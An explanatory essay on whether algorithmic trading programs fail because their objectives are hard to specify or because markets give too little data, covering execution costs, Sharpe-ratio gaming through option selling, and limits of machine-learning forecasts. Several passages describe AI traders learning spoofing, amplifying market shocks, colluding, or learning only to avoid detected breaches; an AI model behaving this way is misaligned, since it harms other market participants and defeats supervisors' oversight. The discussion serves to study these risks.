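# Algorithmic trading, hard-to-specify objectives and human judgement

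## What trading systems are asked to do

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to choose, price or carry out purchases and sales of financial assets such as shares, bonds and currencies. The programs range from a few lines of fixed instructions to systems that learn from millions of past trades. Many firms now rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, according to *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that drafts standards of conduct for wholesale markets.

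Trading programs do some jobs better than people, and others badly or even harmfully. One explanation is that programs do well when their owners can write down in full what they want, and badly when they can't. A rival explanation is that markets offer too little data to learn from, so even a perfectly stated goal would not help. The two are easy to confuse because jobs with unclear goals often have little data as well. Telling them apart requires looking first at the jobs programs are given.

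### Five jobs

In *Money Machines*, a 2019 interview in Logic, an anonymous algorithmic trader splits the field into deciding how to buy or sell something and deciding what to own.

Order execution begins after a fund manager has decided, for example, to buy 10,000 shares. A program then picks the time, trading venue and size of each piece of the order. Sending the whole order at once would push the price up, an effect traders call market impact. Spreading the order over the day reduces the impact but exposes the buyer to price changes in the meantime.

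A market maker offers to buy at one price and to sell at a slightly higher one, and profits from the difference. The program that sets those prices has to avoid accumulating shares just before they fall, and to widen the gap between the prices when the traders on the other side probably know something the market maker doesn't. Risk.net reported in *AI ‘lab’ or no, banks triangulate towards a common approach* that the trading desks at the bank ING built their own machine-learning algorithms for this.

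Hedging means trading to reduce a risk the firm already carries. A bank that has sold a client the right to buy shares at a fixed price loses money if the shares rise, so it holds some of the shares and adjusts the holding as the price moves. Every adjustment costs money, so the program has to balance that cost against the remaining risk.

Forecasting returns helps a fund decide what to own. The program estimates which assets will rise or fall, and by how much, over periods from seconds to years. Logic's trader gives the example of a "sentiment" score, which a specialist firm compiles from Twitter posts and a fund feeds into a model that picks shares. Such signals quickly lose their predictive value, so the fund has to trade on them fast.

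Managing a whole portfolio includes all of the above tasks. A person or a program has to decide how much of each asset to hold, given the forecasts, the risks and the owner's need for cash. The oldest automated version is simple enough to run on a spreadsheet. Classic pension portfolios put 60% into the shares of large companies and 40% into bonds.

### Four kinds of program

That 60/40 split is a coded rule. A person writes every step, and the computer carries the steps out.

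To train a forecasting model, a person chooses the data and a measure of error, and the computer adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions closely fit past examples. The trained model produces a prediction, such as tomorrow's trading volume, and whether to trade on it is a separate decision.

In reinforcement learning, the program takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to collect more reward, without being given the right answers. This is awkward in a market because the program's own orders move the prices that determine its reward.

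A language-model trading agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, reads news, accounts and prices and then chooses trades. Its owner can state the goal in ordinary words, such as "grow this portfolio prudently". This is convenient, but the model then has to decide what "prudently" means.

Working trading systems combine parts that do different jobs. FMSB describes an illustrative currency dealer whose system uses language models, several steps away from any client, to turn news and central-bank text into signals. Statistical models combine these signals with market data to predict prices and trading costs. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the timing of orders and the prices that clients see, and fixed checks on size, price and total position are applied before anything reaches the market. For such a system, one has to ask whether each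 part has a clear goal, rather than whether "the AI" as a whole does.

### When an objective is well specified

A trading system's objective function is the formula whose value its builders want it to maximise or minimise. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three things that people tend to conflate as the "goal": what the designer wants (the ideal specification), what the designer writes into the system (the design specification), and what the system actually does (the revealed specification). The design specification is typically a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal, and good proxies get harder to find as tasks get more complex.

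The Sharpe ratio is a popular proxy for good investing. It is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. If a fund earns 8% a year on average while safe government bills pay 3%, and the standard deviation is 10%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. Investors often compute the ratio first in a backtest, a trial of the trading rule on past data.

For the dispute at hand, an objective counts as well specified when it passes three tests:

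1. Its owner can measure it.
2. It includes everything the owner cares about.
3. It still tracks the owner's goal when a system pushes hard on it.

An objective that fails any of these requirements is ill specified. "Invest prudently" fails because it gives no way to measure prudence. "Make as much profit as possible" is easy to measure but incomplete, because it omits the owner's wish to stay within the law.

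Some measures fail when a program optimizes them hard, and these failures are harder to notice. Selling insurance against market crashes brings in a small, steady premium, so the strategy's Sharpe ratio can look superb for years until a crash comes. This does little harm to an investor who considers the Sharpe ratio among other things, but a program that searches thousands of strategies for the highest ratio is quite likely to select this one.

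Passing all three tests does not make a system safe. Rudner and Toner point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm if its designer has bad intentions or something unrelated to the objective breaks. A better objective would not fix a fault that makes a trading firm's software send the same order a thousand times.

### A clear objective, worked through

Order execution comes closest to passing. Suppose a buyer decides to buy 10,000 shares when the price is $50. By the end of the day, the program has bought 9,500 of them at an average of $50.06. The other 500 are still unbought and now cost $50.40 each.

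The usual yardstick is implementation shortfall, the gap between the value of the trade at the price when the buyer decided on it and the value achieved. For a purchase, leaving out fees:

shortfall = shares bought × (average price paid − decision price) + shares missed × (closing price − decision price)

= 9,500 × $0.06 + 500 × $0.40

= $570 + $200 = $770

The order was worth $500,000 at the decision price, so the shortfall is 0.154% of it, or 15.4 hundredths of a percent.

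Anyone with the order records and the closing price can compute this. The second term, for the missed shares, penalises a program for buying too little. Without it, the score would be $570 on the $475,000 of shares actually bought, or only 0.12%. A program that bought 1,000 shares at exactly $50 and then stopped would do even better, with a perfect score of zero, though its owner would go without 9,000 shares in a rising market. With the second term included, the same behaviour costs $3,600, or 0.72%.

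The formula is less clearly complete. It leaves out how much the result might vary from day to day, which many buyers care about, though execution specialists have a standard way of adding this. It also contains nothing about other people in the market. FMSB suggests that a reinforcement learner pursuing only execution quality might learn to place large orders on the opposite side of the market and quickly cancel them to help get its real orders filled, which is a form of market manipulation. Execution therefore has a clear objective as long as the program can choose only how to split and time genuine orders, but the same formula becomes incomplete if the program has more freedom.

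### Clear goals and plentiful data

An owner's goal can be easy or hard to state clearly, and in either case there can be a lot of evidence about how to reach it or only a little.

| | Much data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Order execution | Forecasting annual stock returns |
| **Incomplete or unclear goal** | Market making with a duty not to manipulate prices | Running a pension fund |

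A large broker's execution program can learn from thousands of orders a day, each scored within hours. A forecaster of annual stock returns has a very clear goal, which is to come close to the year's actual return, but fifty years of history contain only fifty yearly results for the market as a whole. Recording prices every second does not help much, because a year of those prices still reflects only one year of economic conditions.

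A market maker has plenty of data, and its profit is easy to express as a formula. Its duty not to manipulate the market is harder to express that way, because whether a cancelled order was manipulation can depend on why the trader placed it.

A pension fund fares badly on both counts. Its trustees want to pay pensions for decades, at a bearable cost to members and employers, without taking frightening risks, and there is no agreed way to weigh those aims against each other. They also find out whether a policy worked only after decades. The 60/40 rule is precise about how to invest, but trustees can follow it to the letter without having settled what the fund is for. Logic's trader recalls that investors who had such rules, and later more mathematical ones, used the output as a baseline and then tweaked it with their own decisions.

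Order execution and pension funds don't help us decide whether trading programs fail because their objectives are hard to specify or because they have too little data. Execution has a clear goal and plenty of data, so both explanations predict success; a pension fund has neither, so both predict trouble. Market making and annual return forecasting are more informative because each has only one of the two problems. Market-making programs have ample data, so if they misbehave, the objective is to blame, while poor forecasts of annual returns must be due to the data because the target is exact. For any particular failure, it is useful to ask whether unlimited data of the same kind would have prevented it.

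The table is rough, since execution data are plentiful for heavily traded shares but much scarcer for other securities. The TRADE's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders* covers an article by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. ESMA saw execution as the most promising use of AI in trading, but called market impact "notoriously hard to model", especially for less liquid securities.

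### How much of this work AI does in 2026

Surveys cover AI, which is narrower than automation. They may leave out a coded rule that slices orders, and FMSB notes that practitioners disagree about whether even some machine learning qualifies as AI.

Most financial firms in Britain use AI, but few let it trade. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority and published in October, drew replies from 196 firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of the 196 firms, 86% use AI. Of the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, 80% have deployed AI agents, but only 2%, about two firms, have agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% have agents that execute trades or expect to within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide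 trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*. "AI" here presumably means newer systems, since much trading is already automated.

The European figures look lower still. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) presents a survey from the third quarter of 2025, in which firms described 836 uses of AI. Portfolio risk management accounted for 20 of them, portfolio optimisation for 19, algorithmic trading for 10, high-frequency trading for 3 and automated investment advice for 2. Together, these made up about 6% of the uses. The rest were mostly drafting, summarising, data processing and similar tasks.

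These counts probably understate the use of AI in trading. Chmiel (2026) explains in *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* that the survey was voluntary and that ESMA asked each firm for no more than three principal uses, so a bank with dozens of trading models could list only three. A third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer. In February, a week before presenting the survey, ESMA (2026) announced new guidance for supervisors and cited the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading as a reason for covering the subject.

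A worldwide survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found much higher figures. It reported that 42% of traditional institutions and 40% of financial technology firms were at least piloting AI for "trading and portfolio intelligence", compared with 79% of all firms for process automation. Including pilots inflates the trading figure, and the category is broad enough to cover an analyst's AI research assistant. The Cambridge researchers observe that firms have invested most where the business case is established and the consequences of failure are limited. This is consistent with the idea that firms adopt AI first for tasks with clear goals, but back-office work also generates many records to learn from, so the pattern does not favour either explanation.

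None of these surveys gives a figure for each of the five jobs. FMSB's review comes closest to describing each job, but it contains no percentages and is based on discussions with FMSB's members, who have some interest in showing that their existing controls are sufficient.

In execution, AI mostly supplies inputs. Typically, a conventional program aims for the day's volume-weighted average price and uses a trained model's forecasts of price and volume. AI also helps choose venues and split orders, and FMSB notes that firms were in many cases doing this at scale before the recent advances. *Everything, everywhere*, Risk.net's survey of 15 uses of AI on banks' trading and sales desks, ranked research first and best execution last, even though best execution has the clearest goal. This may be because banks see little need for new AI where older algorithms already do the job.

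Market makers use AI to forecast the prices at which to quote and, in more advanced designs, to adjust those prices as conditions change. FMSB includes hedging costs in its list of sample uses but does not say how common this use is. More complex methods were still rare across securities markets two years earlier, when Bagattini (2024), an ESMA analyst, described regressions and decision trees as widespread and neural networks and reinforcement learning as cutting-edge.

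On forecasting, A-Team Insight reports that a Bloomberg survey of 150 leaders of quantitative investment teams found machine learning well established, with stock selection among its most common uses. The survey also found that 54% had not adopted generative AI, which includes language models. On whole portfolios, Logic's trader said in 2019 that sophisticated quantitative investors rarely intervene in a live model's trades, while most traditional investors treat models as guidance.

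Language-model agents are the newest kind of trading system. In February 2026, FMSB believed that no one in wholesale markets was using generative AI to trade directly. Retail brokers have moved faster. Chmiel reports that in June Capital.com connected AI agents to trading for its clients in the Middle East and North Africa, and that it requires two confirmations before an order goes through.

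## The view that the objective is the weak point

Few firms let an AI system decide trades by itself, so the argument that the objective is the weak point relies partly on thought experiments about systems nobody has built. The rest of the argument relies on less vivid but stronger evidence from research on human fund managers whose pay depends on a formula.

Jonathan Hall presented the thought experiments in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech at the University of Exeter. He is a former trader who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to financial stability. Hall separates model failure, where a model doesn't do what its builders asked, from model misspecification, where it does what they asked but the request was a mistake.

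His example of model failure is an image classifier that labelled a panda a gibbon, with great confidence, after researchers altered the photograph too slightly for a person to see. A network that takes prices as input might flip from "buy" to "strong sell" after an equally tiny change, and its supervisor would struggle to tell whether the new signal was an error or reflected something real.

Hall illustrates misspecification with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and ends up using the whole universe to make them. In the market version, each trader tries to maximise return, while the public wants accurate prices and a market that doesn't collapse. These goals usually align, because a trader who buys an underpriced asset pushes its price towards its value. But Hall cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends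 to break down once people use it to control something. The link between private profit and a healthy market could break down in this way if powerful systems pursue profit alone.

### Val and Flo

Hall imagines two such systems. "Val" estimates what an asset is really worth, buys below that value and sells above it. It learns from past prices and economic data, and people then fine-tune it by choosing between pairs of its proposals. Val beats human traders, so money flows to it and to systems like it. They borrow more and more to keep their returns up, and then something unexpected happens. Hall had seen this in 1998, when the hedge fund LTCM, whose founders included Nobel laureates, almost collapsed and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

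Val only weakly supports the view that objectives are to blame. Hall attributes its likely failures to flawed training or a sudden change in the market, and he notes that LTCM's risk calculations left out data from volatile periods such as 1987. These points are closer to the rival explanation that markets offer too little to learn from.

"Flo" is the better example. It predicts what other traders will do and trades ahead of them, whatever the asset is worth. If Flo earned most when markets were unstable, it might learn to make shocks bigger. Nobody would notice on an ordinary day, because the behaviour would appear only when a shock arrived. This would not be a malfunction, and more data would only make Flo better at it. Hall said he saw no such system in the market in 2024, although Goldstein (2026) describes simulations in which AI traders learn to collude.

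Whether Flo's objective is badly specified depends on what the firm wants. A firm that cares only about profit gets what it wants from Flo, at least until a regulator intervenes. Its objective is well specified, and other people bear the harm. That is a conflict of interest, and a more careful formula won't fix it unless somebody gives the firm a reason to care about that harm. A firm that wants to profit *within the law*, however, does have a specification problem.

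Hall's committee has since taken up the idea. It published the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), and the news report *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* describes the committee's concern that models might learn that there are more chances to profit when markets are under stress. In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) reports that Hall last month repeated his warning about collusion and volatility.

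Much of what the Bank has said this year is about a different danger, that many systems will react alike. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes tests for "herding", and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee's November assessment examined agents responding to similar information. Programs can herd even if each one has exactly the objective its owner intended.

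### A goal that is too easy to write

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues that algorithmic trading is a more realistic example of dangerous AI than the paperclip factory. A trading system earns money long before it approaches human intelligence, so its owner has a reason to keep improving it. The owner can never stop, because rivals are improving their systems too and nobody runs out of uses for money. A system also trades better when it has a better model of the whole human world, including its psychology, economics and technology.

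Kosoy's most interesting point is that the goal is simple and could be little more than the balance of a bank account. People who build an assistant have to teach it what its users want, and some of that work may make it safer. A trading firm can skip that work. Because a bank balance is so easy to measure, people can easily overlook how much it leaves out.

The larger forecast is doubtful. The biggest fortunes come from building companies, not from trading, so trading is not an obvious place to expect the most powerful AI. Large models are also too slow for the fastest trading, although one could design the fast program that does it. The point about simplicity holds even if the forecast is wrong, and it applies to systems far weaker than the ones Kosoy has in mind.

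### What the usual formulas leave out

Of the objectives a trading program could be given, profit leaves out the most. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, writes that return is usually the typical hedge fund manager's only objective. The institutions that supply the money also care about risk and their legal duties, and want to understand how the manager invests. A program trained on profit alone shares the manager's objective but doesn't account for the client's other concerns.

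The textbook remedy, mean-variance utility, subtracts a penalty for risk:

utility = expected return − ½ × risk aversion × variance

Variance is the square of volatility, which is the standard deviation of returns. Risk aversion is a number for how much return the owner would give up to avoid risk. The answer is the guaranteed return that the owner would find just as good as the gamble. Here are two portfolios:

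| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 8% | 5% |
| Volatility | 18% | 8% |
| Utility at risk aversion 2 | 4.76% | 4.36% |
| Utility at risk aversion 4 | 1.52% | 3.72% |

A ranks above B when this number is 2, but B ranks above A when it is 4, with the switch at about 2.3. Economists can't observe the number directly, so they infer it from behaviour. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) collects estimates from 0.2 to 10. Two competent advisers could read that literature and set up the same client's system to hold opposite portfolios, each citing a precise formula.

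The Sharpe ratio avoids the unknown number by dividing return by volatility, but it counts variation in the size of gains as risk. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this problem with an imaginary analyst who has perfect foresight within each industry. The analyst knows whether General Motors will beat Ford, but not whether either will beat Intel, and every year bets on the better half of each industry and against the worse half. On American data from 1981 to 1999, this strategy never has a losing year and gains about 64% a year in a typical industry. Yet its Sharpe ratio across all industries is only 4.26, because the gains vary from year to year.

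The paper then works out how to get the highest Sharpe ratio with no foresight at all. The answer is to sell options, mainly far from the current price. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at a fixed price, so it works as insurance against a fall; a call option gives the right to buy. Whoever sells both collects steady premiums, gives up the largest gains and takes a huge loss in a crash. For each possible outcome, the ideal return above the risk-free rate is

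excess return = average excess return + constant × (1 − q/p)

where p is the outcome's real probability and q is the probability implied by what the market charges for a payment in that outcome. People pay dearly for protection against crashes, so q/p is highest there, and that is where the strategy takes its losses. Since q/p can't fall below zero, the gains have a ceiling.

A program that maximises the Sharpe ratio can reach this strategy without any intention to deceive. This is another example of Goodhart's law. A high Sharpe ratio is some evidence of skill among ordinary funds, but much weaker evidence once a program has searched for the highest one.

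### Fifty-nine good months

Suppose the risk-free rate is zero, and a strategy earns 1% a month with a monthly volatility of 0.5%. Multiplying by the square root of 12 turns the monthly Sharpe ratio into an annual one:

(1% ÷ 0.5%) × √12 ≈ 6.9

This beats the analyst with perfect foresight. The strategy keeps it up for 59 months and loses 40% in the sixtieth. An investor who started with $100 had about $180 before the loss, and now has

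$100 × 1.01⁵⁹ × 0.60 ≈ $108

That is a gain of 8% in five years, or about 1.5% a year. Over all 60 months the Sharpe ratio is roughly 0.2.

Lo constructed a more realistic example from actual market prices. His imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, only sold puts on the S&P 500 share index, with strike prices about 7% below the index's current level. From 1992 to 1999 it would have had a Sharpe ratio of 1.94, against 0.98 for the index, and only 6 losing months out of 96. Goetzmann and colleagues retell a press account of a real hedge fund in Dallas that boasted of having the best Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. It appears to have achieved this partly by selling puts, and the Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million on its investment in the fund.

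Good records of this kind are easy to produce. Foster and Young (2007) prove in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no skill can copy any series of returns above a benchmark with a calculable probability. To add 1% in a month, the manager sells options that have at most about a 1% chance of wiping out the fund. The manager's chance of getting through 59 such months, and so matching the record in the example, is at least 1 ÷ 1.01⁵⁹, or about 56%.

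This problem is due partly to a shortage of data and partly to the objective. With thousands of months of data, an investor would have seen several crashes, and the ratio of 6.9 would have fallen to its true level. Lo calculates that it takes 475 years of records to estimate the probability of a one-in-twenty-years event with a standard error of one percentage point. But the option-selling strategy that Goetzmann and colleagues derive has the highest *true* Sharpe ratio, not just the highest in a short sample, so a program maximizing the Sharpe ratio would still choose it even with unlimited data.

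Some owners add a drawdown limit, which makes the program cut its positions or stop trading once the fund has fallen by, say, 10% from its peak. In the example, this does nothing for 59 months. If the whole loss then comes overnight, the limit takes effect too late, and selling may only lock the loss in. It can help more with slower declines. *The economics of hedge funds* centres its account of risk-taking on a manager who fears losing the fund and therefore borrows less after a bad run. But a drawdown limit doesn't account for what happens when many funds hit similar limits together. Hall points to flash crashes, in which selling by fast-trading firms set off still more selling.

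### A score that managers can't game

*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch, 2007) formalizes such examples. It shows that managers can game the popular performance measures, and that the effect can be substantial even when trading is expensive. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a measure exists that managers can't game.

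Rácz sets out what such a measure has to do. It must give each fund a single score, based on percentage returns and not on the fund's size. A manager without special information must not be able to raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark, while one with real information must be able to. And the measure must fit the standard theory of how markets reach equilibrium. With monthly returns r and a risk-free rate of zero, the measure is

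score = 12 ÷ (1 − ρ) × ln(average of (1 + r)^(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the owner's risk aversion. When ρ is above 1, large losses weigh very heavily. With ρ at 2, the 60 months in the example score about −1.6% a year, meaning that the owner would have been as happy with an account that steadily lost 1.6% a year. With ρ at 4 the score is about −12%, even though the strategy made money.

This is a real improvement, but after 59 months the same formula would have given a score of nearly +12%. The proof concerns expected scores, averaged over all possible outcomes, so an unskilled manager can still look brilliant for years. The formula also again depends on ρ, which nobody can observe. Its inventors used values between 2 and 4, and the ranking of portfolios A and B reverses within that range.

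Gaming on this scale may not be common. Rácz reports that Brown and colleagues screened 1,710 hedge funds in 2010 for signs of manipulated or artificially smoothed returns, and flagged 34 of them, or 2%. The screen targeted extreme cases and would have missed subtler ones, but the result gives little reason to think that most managers were doing this.

### People chase proxies too

Nearly all of this research is about people, so one could reply that the problem is not new to machines. Human traders work for bonuses, and they too sell insurance until the crash comes. *Option Strategies* quotes a letter from the hedge fund manager Victor Niederhoffer telling his investors that, after a long run of success, they had all suffered very large losses. Hall accepts the comparison. A human trader has the same incentive as Flo to make a crisis worse, and Britain has market-abuse rules to deal with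 it.

The reply is correct, and it counts against anyone who thinks that replacing the program with a person removes the problem. The formulas are still flawed, but a person's formula is supplemented by more checks than a program's. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2006), in *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, studied managers at car dealerships and found that employers use rewards decided afterwards, such as promotion or more autonomy, to deter people from manipulating their numbers. That finding may not carry over to hedge funds. A boss can ask how a suspiciously good quarter happened, whereas a reinforcement learner may collect its reward millions of times before anyone asks. Its owners can still inspect and retrain it, so the difference is one of degree.

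### Adding what is missing

A practical response to a formula that leaves something out is to add what is missing or forbid the bad behaviour outright. There is good support for this. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* shows that trading restrictions are essential to a manager's contract, because without them the manager can trade in ways that undo the fee's incentives. *Performance measure properties and incentive system design* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2009) finds that dealerships are more likely to add a second or third bonus measure when it can offset distortion in the first. Constraints work best when they make bad actions impossible, as when an execution program can handle only genuine orders.

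Forbidding a *kind* of behaviour is harder. Suppose an investor who has learned about Capital Decimation Partners bans options. Lo's second imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, would comply, because it owns only shares and cash. It buys more of a share as the price falls and sells as the price rises, in amounts that reproduce the profits and losses of having sold a put. In one week of Lo's example, the price drops from $40.25 to $36.50 and the fund's holding rises from 5,850 shares to 33,013. An investor who could see every position would probably conclude that the manager liked to buy cheap shares. A program without access to options could arrive at the same pattern, since the pattern consists entirely of ordinary trades.

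Foster and Young, in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, find that unskilled managers can still capture a sizeable share of the fees even when investors postpone payment, claw back bonuses or impose penalties for poor results.

Finance has the advantage of a written rule book, and Hall has proposed training systems on it. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* describes a webinar in which he called finance an interesting case study because, if developers can't align a system with clear regulations, they will find it much harder to align one with human morals. He also worried that a system might learn only to avoid being caught. If training punishes the breaches that supervisors detect, then "no detected breaches" is another proxy that the system has a reason to exploit.

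## The view that markets give too little to learn from

Forecasting stock returns has a clear goal but scarce data, so if programs do it badly, the objective can hardly be the reason. In *Can Machines “Learn” Finance?*, Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020) blame the data. All three worked at AQR Capital Management, a firm that invests using computer models, so they were unlikely to be hostile to the method. They observe that machine learning had its famous successes where examples were plentiful and the signal was strong compared with the noise. The image-recognition network AlexNet has about 61 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and setting them takes an enormous collection of photographs. The signal in those photographs is strong, since a person can say almost without error which of them show a cat. Engineers can also produce more data when they need it, for example by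 driving a self-driving car another 100,000 miles, whereas investors get more data on stock returns only as time passes.

### Twelve observations a year

Israel and colleagues argue that the size of a model is limited by the number of separate outcomes it can learn from. The satellite images, web traffic and news text that fund managers call "big data" are all inputs, not outcomes. Large investors can't afford to trade much more often than monthly, so they get twelve outcomes a year, or a few hundred over the known history of a currency or commodity. Stocks provide a few hundred thousand because thousands of companies trade at once, but stocks tend to rise and fall together. The average correlation among 100 widely studied portfolios of American shares is 71%.

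Forecasting further ahead strengthens the signal but uses up the observations. The article illustrates this with American market returns from 1926 to 2018 and a single predictor, the price of shares relative to their past earnings. R² is the share of the variation in returns that the predictor accounts for:

| Forecast horizon | R² | Separate observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5% | 1,115 |
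| 1 year | 7.7% | 93 |
| 3 years | 28.3% | 31 |
| 5 years | 29.6% | 19 |

Even these R² figures are generous, because they come from fitting a line to the same data that it then explains.

Measuring the five-year return every month would not turn 19 observations into a thousand, because neighbouring periods share most of their months. *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail* (López de Prado, 2017) compares such data to blood samples after someone in the laboratory has spilled some of each tube into the next nine, so that it's no longer clear which patients have high cholesterol.

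Trading costs provide far more data than monthly returns do. One study of these costs that Israel and colleagues cite used 11 million orders, which brokers had split into 4.4 billion smaller ones. A model of trading costs can therefore be far richer than a model of monthly returns. Both models have exact targets, so the clarity of the goal can't explain that difference. This is the best argument for the data view. However, Israel and colleagues don't measure how much better the cost models perform, but infer their advantage from the amount of data.

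### Telling skill from luck

An average stock is expected to return about 5% a year more than cash, with a volatility of nearly 40%. To judge whether an average return is more than luck, statisticians divide it by its likely error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of years. The result is the t-statistic:

t = average excess return ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √years) = annual Sharpe ratio × √years

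A common rule is to take a strategy seriously when t reaches 2, which a worthless strategy manages by luck about 2% of the time. The number of years this takes depends on the strategy's true Sharpe ratio:

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years until t is expected to reach 2 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.125 | 256 |

The average stock is in the bottom row, because 5% divided by 40% is 0.125. A strategy with a ratio of 0.5 would be respectable, but after 16 years it has only an even chance of having passed the test, because it may have had bad luck. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 32 years.

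The same arithmetic shows why recording prices more often doesn't help. With 252 trading days in a year, a yearly ratio of 0.5 is a daily ratio of 0.5 ÷ √252, or about 0.0315. Sixteen years contain 4,032 trading days, and 0.0315 × √4,032 is 2 again.

This arithmetic doesn't constrain high-frequency traders, because they make a huge number of separate bets and can score each one almost at once. If their true ratio is 5, two months are enough. Israel and colleagues accept that such firms can use much larger models, but only with small sums, because large orders at that speed would move prices and erase the profit.

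### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

The usual interpretation of a t-statistic is valid only if one strategy was tested once. López de Prado describes firms that hire 50 PhDs and tell each to produce a strategy within six months. Each PhD tries ideas on the same past data until a backtest looks good. At the usual false-positive rate of 5%, this typically takes about 20 attempts, even if none of the ideas is any good.

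He also gives a formula for how good the best of N worthless strategies will look:

expected best ratio ≈ [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))] × spread

Here γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. Z⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The spread is the standard deviation of the measured Sharpe ratios, which for worthless strategies is roughly 1 ÷ √years. For 1,000 strategies and five years of data,

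(0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38) × 1/√5 ≈ 3.26 × 0.447 ≈ 1.46

The best of 1,000 unrelated strategies appears to have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.46 and a t-statistic of 3.26, although its true Sharpe ratio is zero. If many of the strategies are variations on one idea, the best will look somewhat less impressive.

López de Prado's remedy is the "deflated" Sharpe ratio, which estimates the probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is higher than the best one expected from N worthless strategies. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.46 over five years scores above 99% if it was the only one tried, but about 50% if it was the best of 1,000. The calculation is easy, but it requires N, which a firm knows only if it has kept a record of its failures.

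One could count this as a badly specified objective, because a high backtest ratio is a proxy and a search through 1,000 strategies optimizes heavily for it. But this problem shrinks with more data, unlike the lure of selling crash insurance. With 500 years of returns, the best of the 1,000 strategies would show a ratio of only about 0.15.

López de Prado relies on two decades of experience rather than a count of failed machine-learning funds. He writes that many of the most successful hedge funds use machine learning, and he attributes most of the failures to avoidable mistakes. In his view, scarce data make those mistakes easy to commit and hard to notice.

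### Patterns that change or disappear

A longer history is useful only if the market still works as it used to. In a debate that Risk.net reported in *Quants warn over flaws in machine learning predictions*, the portfolio manager Nicholas Harper imagined a program that learns to recognise dogs from a million examples, and then all dogs lose their hair. He said finance is "a lot of dogs without hair". David Jessop of UBS added that a computer can play Go against itself any number of times, but there is only one sample of market data.

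Nick Granger, of the hedge fund firm Man AHL, replied that older quantitative models also break when markets change, and that a learning algorithm can at least learn again. He was right, but learning again takes new data. A pattern with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 that lasts five years has an expected t-statistic of only about 1.1 by the time it ends. Harper's answer was to add human intuition about which parts of the past are relevant. That intuition needs evidence too, since people have lived through the same few changes of market regime.

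Modellers usually cope with drifting prices by working with returns, whose statistics are steadier. López de Prado objects that this throws away most of the memory in the data. For S&P 500 futures, the correlation between returns and the original price series is only 0.05. He recommends a partial transformation that keeps the correlation at about 0.995 and still passes a standard test of stability. If he is right, modellers lose some of the signal when they convert prices to returns.

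Competition also weakens the signal. A trader with good reason to expect a price to rise buys until it has risen, which removes the pattern. Israel and colleagues therefore regard the weak signal as a permanent feature of markets. They contrast this with image recognition, where cats don't turn into dogs once software has learned to recognise them. Some predictability survives in markets because trading on it is risky, expensive or illegal.

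There is good evidence that published patterns fade. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) followed 97 signals from academic papers. Profits were 26% lower in the years just after each paper's data ended and 58% lower after publication. The 26% drop is an estimate of how much of the original profit came from luck and from searching the data for patterns. Much of the further drop probably came from investors trading on the papers. *6. Signal and Noise*, from the newsletter arpitrage, puts the number of published signals at over 300 and notes that many fail rigorous tests on new data.

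### What machine learning has achieved

Even so, machine learning does forecast stock returns a little. In the best-known test, *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) used monthly returns of nearly 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016. They built over 900 predictors from 94 characteristics of each company, eight economic indicators and the company's industry. They first trained the models on the first 18 years, used the next 12 to choose the models' settings, and tested them on the last 30, retraining them each year as the data grew.

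An ordinary regression on all the predictors had an out-of-sample R² of −3.46%, which is worse than forecasting zero every time. A regression on only three predictors had an R² of 0.16%, and the best neural network had 0.40%. That network had three hidden layers, and deeper ones did no better, which fits the view that the data can't support very elaborate models.

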